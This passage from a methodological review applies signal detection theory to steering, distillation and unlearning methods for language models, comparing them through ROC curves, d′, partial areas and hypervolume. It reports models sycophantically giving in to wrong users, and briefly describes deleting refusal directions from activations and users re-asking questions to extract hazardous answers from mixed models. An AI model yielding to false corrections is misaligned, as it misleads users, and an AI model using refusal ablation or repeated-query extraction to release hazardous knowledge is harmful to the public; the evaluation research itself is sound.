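Joad and colleagues conclude that the vectors act as a single control knob and differ mainly in how they make the model word its refusals. The agreement at strength 100 is poor evidence for this, because any two vectors that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. The row for strength 10 is more convincing. They don't report *d′*, but it works out to between 2.0 and 2.5 for all 11 vectors, a spread that samples of this size could produce by chance.

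Even if the vectors share one trade-off, it may not come from a change in criterion alone. With the vector for incomplete questions, the model's refusals of benign prompts rose from 20% at strength 10 to 47% at strength 60, while its refusals of prompts it should decline stayed at 94%. At a constant *d′*, that 94% should have risen to about 99%. Either stronger steering reduced the model's sensitivity or the two distributions have different widths, and we can't determine which from the refusal rates alone.

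The unsteered baseline is unreliable too. Joad and colleagues chose test prompts so that the unsteered model would wrongly answer half of the prompts it should decline and wrongly refuse half of the benign ones, which sets *d′* to 0. When they reran Llama-3-8B on its prompts without steering, it refused 44% of the prompts it should decline and 26% of the benign ones, instead of 50% of each. Measuring steering against that baseline would therefore include an improvement that occurs without steering.

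### Training

Steering lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the vector. Dong and colleagues made the change permanent by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The teacher was a steered copy of the model, and the student was the same model without steering. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers to FLIPACT questions. These are the results on questions that neither kind of student had seen:

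| Model | *a*: before | *a*: distilled | *a*: correct answers | τ: before | τ: distilled | τ: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Distillation moved the crossing point a long way but did not significantly change the slope, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. However, the teacher's strength again came from settings that kept sensitivity close to its original value.

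The best evidence that distillation preserves sensitivity comes from other tests, which played no part in choosing the strength. Dong and colleagues took the log-probability that a student gave to acting, minus that of the strongest alternative, as its evidence for each question. They could then move the threshold after the fact and measure the whole ROC curve. For four students on five tests, the AUC never changed by more than 0.012, and in all 20 cases they could rule out a change of more than 0.02. The criterion moved toward acting on every test, including a sixth without usable probabilities. (They left out one model on that test because its original result did not reproduce.)

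These curves also show that *d′* from a single operating point can be misleading. On QuestBench, where the model judges whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, *d′* for Qwen3-8B rose by 0.72 after distillation. That would normally count as a large gain in sensitivity, but the AUC fell slightly, by 0.012. *d′* rose mostly because the original model's plot of z(H) against z(FA) has a slope of 1.42 instead of 1. On a line that steep, the observed fall of 1.99 in *c* raises z(FA) by about 1.6 and z(H) by about 2.3. This adds about 0.7 to *d′*, nearly the whole rise, without any change of curve.

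The students mostly learned to prefer "Yes". On FLIPACT's original wording, the distilled Qwen3-8B chose to use the tool 30 percentage points more often than before, but on the reversed wordings it did so 11 points less often. If it had only become more willing to act, it would have used the tool more often on both.

Dong and colleagues then distilled two models from an unsteered teacher with a constant added to its score for "Yes". On two tests without a "Yes" answer, the steered teacher's students moved further toward acting than the "Yes" teacher's students did, so they had learned more than a preference for the word. On Qwen3-8B, however, the "Yes" teacher alone produced half to three-quarters of the shift.

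Training on correct answers did raise sensitivity. The slope rose by about 0.5 to 1.2, and accuracy on the unseen questions rose by 17 to 24 points. The criterion also moved. Qwen3-8B's τ fell from 2.33 to −0.02, whereas the steeper slope would have lowered it only to about 1.0 if *a* × τ had stayed the same.

The gain did not carry over to other tests, where *d′* rose for some students and fell for others. Copies trained on shuffled answers changed about as much. The students had become better at judging tools in FLIPACT's short physical scenes, but that skill apparently has little to do with knowing when to call a function or ask a question.

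### From refusing to removing

The findings apply most directly to removal methods that work through the model's own decision to respond, such as prompts and steering vectors that make it refuse. If such a method moves only the criterion, it flips responses in the order the model already ranks the prompts, so it has the same sensitivity as the model. Two such methods would trace the same curve, and any ranking of them would reflect only their strength.

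A new steering method should therefore have to outperform the simplest available change of criterion. On tests with a fixed set of answers, Dong and colleagues added a constant to the score of the answer that stands for acting, and used 50 labeled examples to choose its size. In 19 of 20 comparisons, this did at least as well as steering tuned in the same way. Free-form text has no equally simple constant, because a refusal can take many forms, but a plain instruction to refuse more or less often could serve as the comparison.

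Unlearning is meant to destroy information, not to make the model less likely to use it. None of the five studies tested an unlearning method or ranked removal methods by *d′*. Unlearning methods also may not all share one curve. In Shkabrii and colleagues' experiment with invented people, RMU and PINT suppressed the target facts about equally, but RMU also destroyed most of the neighboring facts and PINT almost none. Applying one method more strongly than the other can't alone explain that difference.

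Joad and colleagues' second experiment suggests that results from adding a behavior may also poorly predict results from removing it. They deleted the directions of their refusal vectors from Gemma-2-9B's activations and counted how many harmful prompts the model no longer refused. The 11 vectors had seemed interchangeable when added, but deleting any one of them removed between 0% and 14.1% of the refusals. Deleting a single direction built from all 11 kinds of prompt removed 81.1%. On Qwen-7B, deleting individual directions removed between 0.9% and 73.5%. These are hit rates without a matching false-alarm rate for damage to ordinary responses, so they can be used to rank the deletions by how many refusals they remove, but not by how selective they are.

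## Does the separation hold when it is tested in language models?

According to signal detection theory, changing the criterion does not change sensitivity. An experimenter can test this by changing something that should affect only the criterion and checking whether sensitivity stays the same. Two studies from 2026 did this with language models, one by varying the sampling temperature and the other by telling the models how common the signal was. If sensitivity changes with the criterion, values of *d′* measured at different strengths aren't comparable, and a study with one operating point per condition can't detect this.

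### Temperature as a criterion

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a high temperature it picks improbable ones more often. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether raising the temperature works like moving a threshold. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 answers in total. Correct answers were the signal cases and wrong answers the noise cases. The evidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, a measure of the model's confidence in it.

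Cacioli preregistered the prediction that the criterion, *c*, would change with temperature while the AUC stayed almost constant, with a tolerance of at most 0.016. The criterion did change, from as low as −2.9 at the lowest temperature to as high as −1.4 at the highest. But the AUC also rose, by 0.071 to 0.146, for every model on both sets of questions.

Cacioli acknowledged from the outset that temperature is an imperfect substitute for a payoff. A listener who learns that false alarms will be penalized more heavily still hears the same tones, but a model at a higher temperature writes different answers, so the signal and noise cases change. The model sometimes picks a very improbable wrong answer, which is easy to tell from a correct one by its probability. This could raise the AUC even as accuracy falls, and accuracy did fall for every model.

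The measurement method may have exaggerated the rise. Cacioli drew each ROC curve by sorting the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width. At low temperatures most answers probably fall into a few of these bins, which would make the measured area too small. Cacioli reported that the AUC was robust to the choice of bins. However, a follow-up paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), used bins with equal numbers of answers, and the AUC for Mistral-7B at a temperature of 1 was 0.855 instead of 0.713 with the original marking.

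The follow-up also corrected the marking. The original program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence. The correction lowered Mistral's AUC to 0.792 and moved it from first to third among four models. The follow-up also found that, for three of the four models, how much information confidence gave about correctness hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. This finding still held after the correction, and it makes temperature look less harmful to the separation. But the measure isn't the AUC, and the range leaves out the extreme temperatures, so the first result may still hold in part.

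Cacioli's first study also tested a system prompt telling the model to be cautious. It moved the criterion *c* by no more than 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, whereas the system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested mainly moved the criterion.

### A stated base rate

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used a manipulation closer to those in human experiments. Six open-weight models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Laubrock varied one sentence in the prompt, which gave the share of AI-written texts in the study as 20%, 50% or 80%. The texts stayed the same, so this test avoids the main flaw of the temperature experiment.

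The evidence score for each text was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". Laubrock calculated the AUC from these scores and converted it to *d′* with the formula *d′* = √2 × z(AUC). The criterion came from the share of texts with a score above zero.

Two versions of six models, three collections of texts and two orders of the answer options gave 72 comparisons between a stated share of 20% and one of 80%. In 14 of them, the model's answers varied enough under every condition for the criterion to move freely:

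| | All 72 comparisons | The 14 with varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| *c* moved | 48 (42 reliably) | 14 (all reliably) |
| *d′* changed reliably | 28 | 3 |
| Average size of the change in *d′* | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Whenever the criterion moved, it moved toward "AI", as it should. Over all 72 comparisons, *c* changed by 1.19 on average, far more than *d′* did. But *d′* also changed reliably in 28 comparisons, when 95% confidence intervals would produce only three or four such changes by chance.

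The sentence raised some texts' scores more than others, so some texts overtook others and the AUC changed. Raising every score by the same amount would have left the order of the texts, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The changes in *d′* were small and went in both directions, but they matter when the effect of interest is also small. Laubrock's main finding was that post-training lowered *d′* on this task by an average of 0.34, only about two and a half times the average change from the stated base rate. The separation is therefore a good approximation here, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in *d′* between two removal methods could come from a difference in criterion.

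Most of the models were also poor at the task. Many had a *d′* close to zero, and some rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The result may not carry over to a removal method that is good at separating target prompts from ordinary ones.

### Saturation

Laubrock counted a model's answers as saturated when it gave the same answer to at least 98% of the texts, which happened in 56% of the conditions. In 24 of the 72 comparisons, the criterion didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both stated shares. The underlying scores could still shift, but too few of them crossed zero to change the answers.

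Saturation is a bigger problem when *d′* comes from the answers themselves, because z is very steep near 0 and 1. A rise from 50% to 51% changes z by 0.03, while a rise from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.27, so a handful of responses can determine the result when rates are close to 0% or 100%.

A test of sycophancy by Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, shows the effect. Simulated users disagreed with a model's answers, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Giving in to a user who was right counted as a hit, and giving in to one who was wrong counted as a false alarm. Llama 3.3 70B gave in 96% to 100% of the time in both cases. Basta and colleagues then added a system prompt that told the model to change an answer only if the change survived a re-check. Here are the published rates for users who claimed authority, with the values of *d′* they imply:

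| System prompt | H | FA | *d′* | Values of *d′* that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.76 |
| Change only after a re-check | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The apparent doubling of sensitivity could be a gain of anywhere from 0.1 to 0.75, because the published rates are rounded to two decimals, which alone makes the first *d′* uncertain by more than half a unit. Basta and colleagues treat Llama's original *d′* as impossible to interpret and attribute part of its measured improvement to moving off the ceiling. GPT-6 Luna had no such ceiling effect, and the same prompt raised its *c* by 0.82 without improving *d′*.

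Laubrock's *d′* mostly avoids this distortion because it is calculated from the scores. Leaving out the saturated conditions therefore mainly removed cases where the criterion had little room to change. *d′* changed reliably in a smaller share of the remaining 14 comparisons (21% against 39%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### One curve with two values of *d′*

Even without saturation, *d′* stays constant along an ROC curve only if the signal and noise distributions are equally wide. If both are normal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line:

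z(H) = *s* × z(FA) + *i*

The slope, *s*, is the standard deviation of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution. It is 1 if the two distributions are equally wide and less than 1 if the signal distribution is wider.

In Cacioli's first study, all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature had slopes below 1, mostly between about 0.5 and 0.85. The follow-up changed the slopes considerably. These are the values for one set of questions at a temperature of 1:

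| Model | First study | New bins | New bins and corrected marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | not tested | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Most of the change came from the new bins rather than the corrected marking. The assumption of equal widths now looks fair for Gemma but poor for Mistral and the base model, whose slopes differ from 1 in opposite directions.

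To see what a wrong assumption costs, take a removal method whose curve is z(H) = 0.6 z(FA) + 0.9. Subtracting z(FA) from both sides gives

*d′* = 0.9 − 0.4 × z(FA)

so *d′* rises as the false-alarm rate falls. The last column shows the AUC that a researcher would infer from each *d′* by assuming equal widths:

| FA | H | *d′* | Inferred AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
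| 0.067 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 1.83 | 0.90 |

All four points lie on the same curve, which has a true AUC of 0.78. If one team ran this method cautiously, with a false-alarm rate of 0.067, and another ran it at 0.50, the first would report a *d′* two-thirds higher, so the same method would appear more sensitive in the first team's results.

With a slope above 1, the bias reverses and the cautious setting looks worse. For a slope of *s*, *d′* changes by (*s* − 1) times the change in z(FA). Moving from a false-alarm rate of 0.50 to 0.067 would raise *d′* by 0.33 at Mistral's corrected slope, lower it by 0.27 at the base model's, and hardly change it at Gemma's. No standard correction can work for all three models, so a researcher has to measure the slope.

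In Zhou's earthquake experiment, the unsteered model's *d′* changed with its threshold. At the original threshold, the model flagged ten buildings and had a *d′* of 1.52. When Zhou lowered the threshold on its probability for "unsafe" until it flagged 38 buildings, *d′* fell to 0.53. Steering with the fear vector also produced 38 flags, with a *d′* of 1.03. Steering therefore seems to reduce sensitivity by 0.49 compared with the original threshold, which is the comparison Zhou reports, but to raise it by 0.50 at an equal number of flags. Neither figure is reliable, because the baseline behind the 1.52 had no false alarms and the difference at 38 flags is only three correct flags (28 with steering and 25 without).

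### Measuring sensitivity without equal widths

The most direct remedy is to test each method at several strengths and compare the observed curves. This requires no assumption about the distributions, but each strength needs its own round of testing and, for unlearning, its own training run. The researcher also has to choose strengths that spread the points out, because the rest of the curve is hard to estimate from several points with rates near 0 or 1.

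With several points, a researcher can also fit the straight line and calculate a version of *d′* that allows for unequal widths:

*d*<sub>a</sub> = *i* × √(2/(1 + *s*²))

This is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It equals *d′* when *s* is 1, and the AUC is Φ(*d*<sub>a</sub>/√2). In the invented example, *d*<sub>a</sub> is 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09 at every strength. (The formula printed in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* attaches *s* to the wrong term, and the follow-up has the correct one.)

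Two points are enough to calculate *d*<sub>a</sub>, but any two points lie on a straight line, so checking the assumption of normal distributions takes at least three. *d*<sub>a</sub> can also depend heavily on where the points lie. Mistral's *d*<sub>a</sub> at a temperature of 1 was 1.97 in the first study, 1.48 with the new bins and 1.12 after the marking was corrected.

A researcher with a graded score for every prompt can calculate the AUC from a single run, as Laubrock did. Calculating it doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed, and saturated answers don't distort it as long as the scores still vary. For a gated method, the score can be the number that the gate compares with its threshold. For questions with fixed answers, it can be the difference in log-probability between two answers, if the model's developer makes these probabilities available. To ensure that the two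 answers were ones the model might actually give, Laubrock left a condition out of the statistical comparisons if their combined probability was below 30%. Free-form responses need another score, such as a grader's rating of how fully the model refused.

An AUC from one run describes how the scores order the prompts at one strength. It doesn't show the order in which responses flip as the strength increases, so it can't replace a sweep over strengths for pruning or unlearning.

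The AUC also depends on which score is used and which cases count as noise. Cacioli measured the log-probabilities that the models assigned to correct answers they hadn't written. Compared with the models' own wrong answers, these correct answers had a *d*<sub>a</sub> of about 0, because a model assigns higher probability to its own wording, even when its answer is wrong. Compared with randomly chosen wrong answers, they had a *d*<sub>a</sub> of 1.7 to 3.4.

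## How can two trade-off curves be compared when they cross?

Testing two methods at several strengths gives a trade-off curve for each. If one curve lies above the other everywhere, the better method is clear. If the curves cross, each method is better over part of the range, and choosing one as better overall requires deciding how much weight to give each part.

### Dominance

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. One curve dominates another if its hit rate is at least as high at every false-alarm rate and higher at some. The curves for Hoffmann and colleagues' radiation plans never crossed, so the plans could be ranked this way.

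Here are two invented removal methods for which dominance fails:

| | Hit rate at FA = 0.02 | Hit rate at FA = 0.05 | Hit rate at FA = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Method B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Suppose we join each method's points with straight lines. Between false-alarm rates of 0.05 and 0.20, A's hit rate rises by 1 percentage point for each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate, and B's rises by 3. A's hit rate is 0.10 higher at the start of this range, so the lines cross at a false-alarm rate of 0.10, where both methods have a hit rate of 0.65.

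Method A is better at every false-alarm rate below 10%, and method B is better at every rate above it. A developer who will accept false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary prompts should therefore choose A, and one who will accept 20% should choose B. A further measure is needed only to give both developers a single overall ranking.

### The convex hull

A developer can also use both methods. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, described the ROC convex hull, which shows what a combination can achieve. Suppose that a developer keeps two altered models and picks one at random for each prompt, choosing model 2 with probability *w*. Then, on average,

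H = (1 − *w*) × H<sub>1</sub> + *w* × H<sub>2</sub>

FA = (1 − *w*) × FA<sub>1</sub> + *w* × FA<sub>2</sub>

As *w* goes from 0 to 1, the operating point moves along the straight line between the two models' points. For example, using A's middle setting for two-thirds of prompts and B's strongest setting for the other third gives a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and a hit rate of 0.717. At the same false-alarm rate, each method alone reaches a hit rate of only 0.65, and only by mixing two of its own settings.

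The convex hull is the tightest outward-bowed line over all the available points. It starts at (0, 0), the unaltered model, and ends at (1, 1), a model that suppresses everything. In the example, it passes through A's two weaker settings and B's strongest one. The other three settings lie below it, so for each of them some mixture does better.

The argument works for any measure that is an average over prompts, including accuracy on MMLU. It doesn't quite work for perplexity, which is the exponential of an average, so mixing gives a slightly lower perplexity than the straight line predicts.

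Choosing randomly between two models has a serious weakness when the target is hazardous knowledge, because users can repeat a question until they have reached both models. The mixture in the example fails to suppress 28% of target prompts if users ask each question once. Users who keep repeating a question will eventually get an answer if either model fails to suppress it. Method A's setting fails on 40% of target prompts, so these users would get answers to at least 40% of the questions. Assigning each prompt permanently to one model would make exact repetition useless, but users could still rephrase the question. The hull is more realistic for habits such as sycophancy, which users have less reason to try to elicit.

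### Averaging weights instead of choosing at random

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, blend two models in another way. They average the weights of the original model and the unlearned one:

*θ*<sub>mixed</sub> = (1 − *α*) × *θ*<sub>original</sub> + *α* × *θ*<sub>unlearned</sub>

Averaging the weights of two models produces a single model, so a user can't reach a second one by repeating a question. But a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the averaged model's performance may not fall on the line between those of the two original models.

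Wang and colleagues measured performance with extraction strength. If a model needs the first 20% of an answer to reproduce the rest, its extraction strength for that answer is 0.8. Extraction strength should be low on target prompts and high on ordinary ones. They chose it over four other metrics because it gave the most consistent results when they attacked the unlearned models, for example by retraining them briefly on the forgotten text. As *α* increased, extraction strength changed smoothly and mostly in one direction.

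Their results for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B let us compare averaging with random choice. The model had to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU. Before unlearning, it scored 0.83 on ordinary prompts and 0.77 on target prompts, and afterward it scored 0 on both. Choosing between these two models at random would therefore lower both scores by the same proportion. The last column gives the score that random choice would produce with the same performance on ordinary prompts:

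| Wording of the questions | Ordinary prompts | Target prompts, averaged weights | Target prompts, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Original | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Rephrased | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

In the first row, averaging removes far more of the target knowledge than random choice would. In the last row, it does worse than random choice, and the averaged model scores higher on rephrased target questions than the original model, which scored 0.41. The results of averaging weights can therefore be well above or below the straight line, so researchers have to test each mixture.

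### Matching retention before comparing removal

Wang and colleagues use these mixtures in a procedure called Unlearning with Control. For each method, they search for the largest *α* at which the model keeps a fixed share of its original score on ordinary prompts (90% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft). They then compare the methods only by their scores on target prompts.

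This changed the comparison between gradient ascent and NPO, its gentler variant. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B when it had to forget 5% of the authors:

| Method | Ordinary, before matching | Target, before matching | Ordinary, after matching | Target, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Before matching, gradient ascent was better at removal and NPO was better at retention, so neither dominated. But gradient ascent had removed the target answers by destroying the model. Restoring that model's performance on ordinary prompts also brought back nearly all of the target answers, whereas the NPO model regained much of its performance and almost none of the target answers.

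The match is only approximate. NPO's 0.72 is 87% of the original score, just under the 90% limit, perhaps because the published search returns the last *α* it tried even if that value failed the test. The 0.06 difference in retention is much smaller than the 0.59 difference in removal, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

NPO didn't always do better, however. Across two models and three sizes of forget set, each method won three of the six comparisons on questions with the original wording. On rephrased questions, NPO won five of the six. Gradient ascent with a KL term also compared better after matching. On Llama-2-7B, it removed more than NPO in all three tests with the original wording.

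Wang and colleagues report that the ranking stays the same for limits between 40% and 90%, but their scores for Llama-2-7B seem to contradict this. Gradient ascent has the lower score on target prompts at a limit of 60% (0.16 against 0.28 for NPO), while NPO has the lower score at 90% (0.12 against 0.70), so the two curves appear to cross.

Checking for dominance removes most of the contradiction. The NPO model chosen under the 90% limit scores 0.72 on ordinary prompts and 0.12 on target prompts. It also satisfies the 60% limit, and it beats both models chosen under that limit on both measures. On a frontier, this model would have remained NPO's best result for every looser limit, so NPO would have won at 60% too. Matching can mislead if the search for *α* misses a better model that retains more.

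Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, object that restoring retention by averaging weakens the unlearning. Averaging does have this drawback, but it matters less in a comparison where every method goes through the same procedure. A greater concern is that averaging explores only one path back to the original model. Training more gently from the start might give a better trade-off, and some methods may benefit from this more than others. Wang and colleagues prefer averaging because retraining takes a lot of compute and small changes in training settings can change the results abruptly.

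### Areas and partial areas

Matching compares two curves at one level of retention, while the area under each curve combines all levels. In the invented example, straight lines from (0, 0) through each method's points to (1, 1) give an area of 0.82 for A and 0.90 for B, so B is better by this measure.

Nearly all of B's lead comes from false-alarm rates above 0.20, where neither method was tested. The area under the line from the strongest setting to (1, 1) is 0.70 for A and 0.78 for B. Within the tested range, B's lead is 0.001.

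A partial area counts only the false-alarm rates up to a limit. For a limit of 0.05, we add a triangle and a trapezoid for each method:

A: (0.02 × 0.40)/2 + 0.03 × (0.40 + 0.60)/2 = 0.0190

B: (0.02 × 0.20)/2 + 0.03 × (0.20 + 0.50)/2 = 0.0125

A now has the larger area under its curve between false-alarm rates of 0 and 0.05. Dividing each area by the width of that range gives the average hit rate over it, which is easier to interpret. The average is 0.38 for A and 0.25 for B.

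The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 0.10, but A's lead at lower rates gives it the larger partial area until the limit reaches about 0.195. With a limit of 0.15, A has the larger partial area, but a developer who planned to use the full 15% would do better with B, which has a hit rate of 0.80 there against A's 0.70. A partial area is therefore most useful to someone who knows the range in which they will run the method but not the exact point.

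### The hypervolume indicator

We can connect operating points with straight lines only if the developer can mix models. Otherwise, only the tested settings count, and we can draw the frontier as a staircase. Its height at each false-alarm rate is the highest hit rate of any tested setting whose false-alarm rate is at or below that level.

The area under the staircase is the hypervolume indicator, a standard measure in multi-objective optimization, where several goals compete. Shkabrii and colleagues trace it to 1999 work by Zitzler and Thiele. *Controllable Machine Unlearning via Gradient Pivoting* (Hwang and Lim, 2025) defines it as the volume of all results that a set of solutions matches or beats, measured from a chosen reference point.

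With two measures, this volume is an area. Take the worst possible outcome as the reference point, with a false-alarm rate of 1 and a hit rate of 0. An operating point (FA<sub>*i*</sub>, H<sub>*i*</sub>) then matches or beats every result in a rectangle that runs from FA<sub>*i*</sub> to 1 horizontally and from 0 to H<sub>*i*</sub> vertically. Now take a thin vertical slice through all the rectangles at a false-alarm rate of *x*. Only points with FA<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *x* have rectangles that reach the slice, and the tallest of these determines its height. That is also the height of the staircase at *x*, so

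hypervolume = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> max{H<sub>*i*</sub> : FA<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *x*} d*x*

For method A this comes to 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.702. Moving the reference point from a false-alarm rate of 1 to a lower limit gives the partial area under the staircase. The table compares staircases with straight lines:

| Range of false-alarm rates | A, lines | B, lines | A, staircase | B, staircase |
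|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.081 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.702 | 0.841 |

In the middle row, B is narrowly ahead if lines join the points, but staircases put A clearly ahead. The strongest settings lie exactly on the limit of 0.20, so their staircase rectangles have no width and B's best result adds nothing to its area. A researcher who reports an area should state both the range and how they joined the points.

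Hwang and Lim used the hypervolume to compare unlearning methods for image models. Their method has a parameter from 0 to 1 that sets the balance in each training step between preserving the model and forgetting the data. They argue that a wide range of trade-offs is valuable because different requests call for different degrees of forgetting, and this variety raises the hypervolume.

Having a range of settings matters less to a developer who needs only one. Suppose a system prompt suppresses 80% of the target behavior with a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Its hypervolume is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, which is less than B's 0.841, but B suppresses only 50% of the behavior at that false-alarm rate.

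Testing a method at more settings also gives it an advantage, because adding a setting can raise the area under a staircase but never lower it. If we tested A at a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and found a hit rate of 0.65, exactly on its straight line, the hypervolume would rise by 0.005 even though we could have predicted that result from the line.

### What no single number can show

A hypervolume ranks any two methods, even when neither dominates the other. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) proved in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* that no finite number of scores, each calculated from a single set of solutions, is enough to determine in every case whether one set dominates another.

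A single score can't always show whether one method dominates another or neither does. Suppose that a higher score always meant dominance and that equal scores meant neither method dominates. If the curves for methods A and B cross, neither dominates, so their scores must be equal. If a third method, A′, is slightly worse than A everywhere but its curve still crosses B's, it must also have the same score as B, and therefore the same score as A. But A dominates A′, so A's score should be higher.

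If one set of operating points dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume. So the set with the larger hypervolume can't be dominated by the other, but it may not dominate the other either. B's hypervolume is 0.841 and A's is 0.702, and from these values alone we can conclude only that A doesn't dominate B.

Zitzler and colleagues showed that measures calculated from both sets together can avoid this limit. For two curves, a simple one is the largest lead each has over the other at the same false-alarm rate. A's largest lead over B is 0.20, at a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and B's largest lead over A is also 0.20, at a false-alarm rate of 0.20. If one lead were zero and the other positive, the method with the positive lead would dominate. Here both are positive, so the curves cross. A drawback is that researchers need two numbers for every pair of methods, or 42 for seven methods.

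### Areas above a retention limit

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, used partial areas to compare unlearning methods. Their method, RULE, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to refuse questions about a person, such as Stephen King, while still answering similar questions about other people. They plotted forgetting against retention, discarded every result below a retention limit, and calculated the area under each method's frontier. They repeated this for four limits between 0.4 and 0.7, because they considered a model with retention below 0.4 to have collapsed. RULE had the largest area at all four limits.

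Using several limits is better than using one, because it shows whether the winner depends on the choice. But the final models in their main results suggest that it might change above 0.7. Lower is better for forgetting here:

| Method | Score on target questions | Score on neighboring questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 |
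| RULE (GRPO version) | 27.7 | 73.7 |

RULE forgets the most and retains the least. Its "Pareto optimality" means that no competitor beats it on both measures, which is also true of the other two methods in this table. With a limit of 75, the RULE model in the table would be excluded and SimNPO would be the best of the remaining methods. An earlier checkpoint from RULE's training might still qualify.

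The areas are also hard to reconcile with these scores. Zhang and colleagues report that gradient ascent and SimNPO have an area of zero once the limit reaches 0.6, although both final models have retention scores well over 70. The areas and the table's scores probably come from different checkpoints or use different scales.

### Frontiers from 2,400 settings

Shkabrii and colleagues made a much larger comparison when they introduced PINT. They trained models with about 2,400 settings of PINT and six other methods, using roughly 2,000 H100 GPU-hours, and drew a frontier for each method on eight tests. The search varied learning rates and other training settings as well as strength, so each frontier shows the best trade-offs found for a method rather than the effect of changing strength alone.

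PINT's mean area was 0.95, and no other method's was above 0.90. PINT had the largest area, or came within 1% of the largest, on six of the eight tests.

The tests use different units, so Shkabrii and colleagues rescaled both axes before calculating the areas. Forgetting runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for the target, which is either the score of a model retrained without the unwanted data or a score known in advance, such as the guessing rate on WMDP. Utility is the share of the original model's performance that remains. On MMLU they count only performance above the 25% that guessing would give. For WMDP, the two scales are

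forgetting = (original WMDP − new WMDP) / (original WMDP − 25%)

utility = (new MMLU − 25%) / (original MMLU − 25%)

For PINT's single result on LLAMA-3-70B, forgetting is (53.0 − 27.6)/(53.0 − 25) = 0.91 and utility is (75.0 − 25)/(75.2 − 25) = 0.996. This one setting would give an area of 0.90.

Subtracting the guessing rate from utility can greatly change a method's area. Suppose a model starts at 60% on MMLU and an unlearning method reduces it to guessing on everything, which scores 25%. Without the subtraction, the model would retain 25/60, or 42%, of its utility, and the method would get an area of 0.42 instead of zero. The subtraction also gives small losses more weight. For LLAMA-3-70B, losing 1 point on MMLU reduces utility by 2.0% instead of 1.3%.

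Both scales stop at 1. On TOFU, NPO and UNDIAL scored higher on utility than the original model, because they fine-tune on ordinary answers that also appear in the utility test. Capping utility at 1 keeps this extra training from raising their scores above the original model's. The cap can also change a ranking. For example, if one method had 110% utility over the first half of the forgetting scale and 80% over the second half, and another had 92% throughout, the first would have the larger area without the cap, 0.95 to 0.92. With the cap, its area would fall to 0.90, below the second method's.

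With the cap on forgetting, a model that forgets more than the retrained model gets the same full score as one that matches it exactly. The privacy metrics in OpenUnlearning, by contrast, penalize a model for forgetting too much.

The area also gives equal weight to every level of forgetting, including levels too low to be useful. If one method keeps all of the model's utility up to 80% forgetting and then ruins the model, and another keeps 78% of utility up to the target, the first has the larger area (0.80 versus 0.78). But a company that has to remove hazardous knowledge completely would need the second method.

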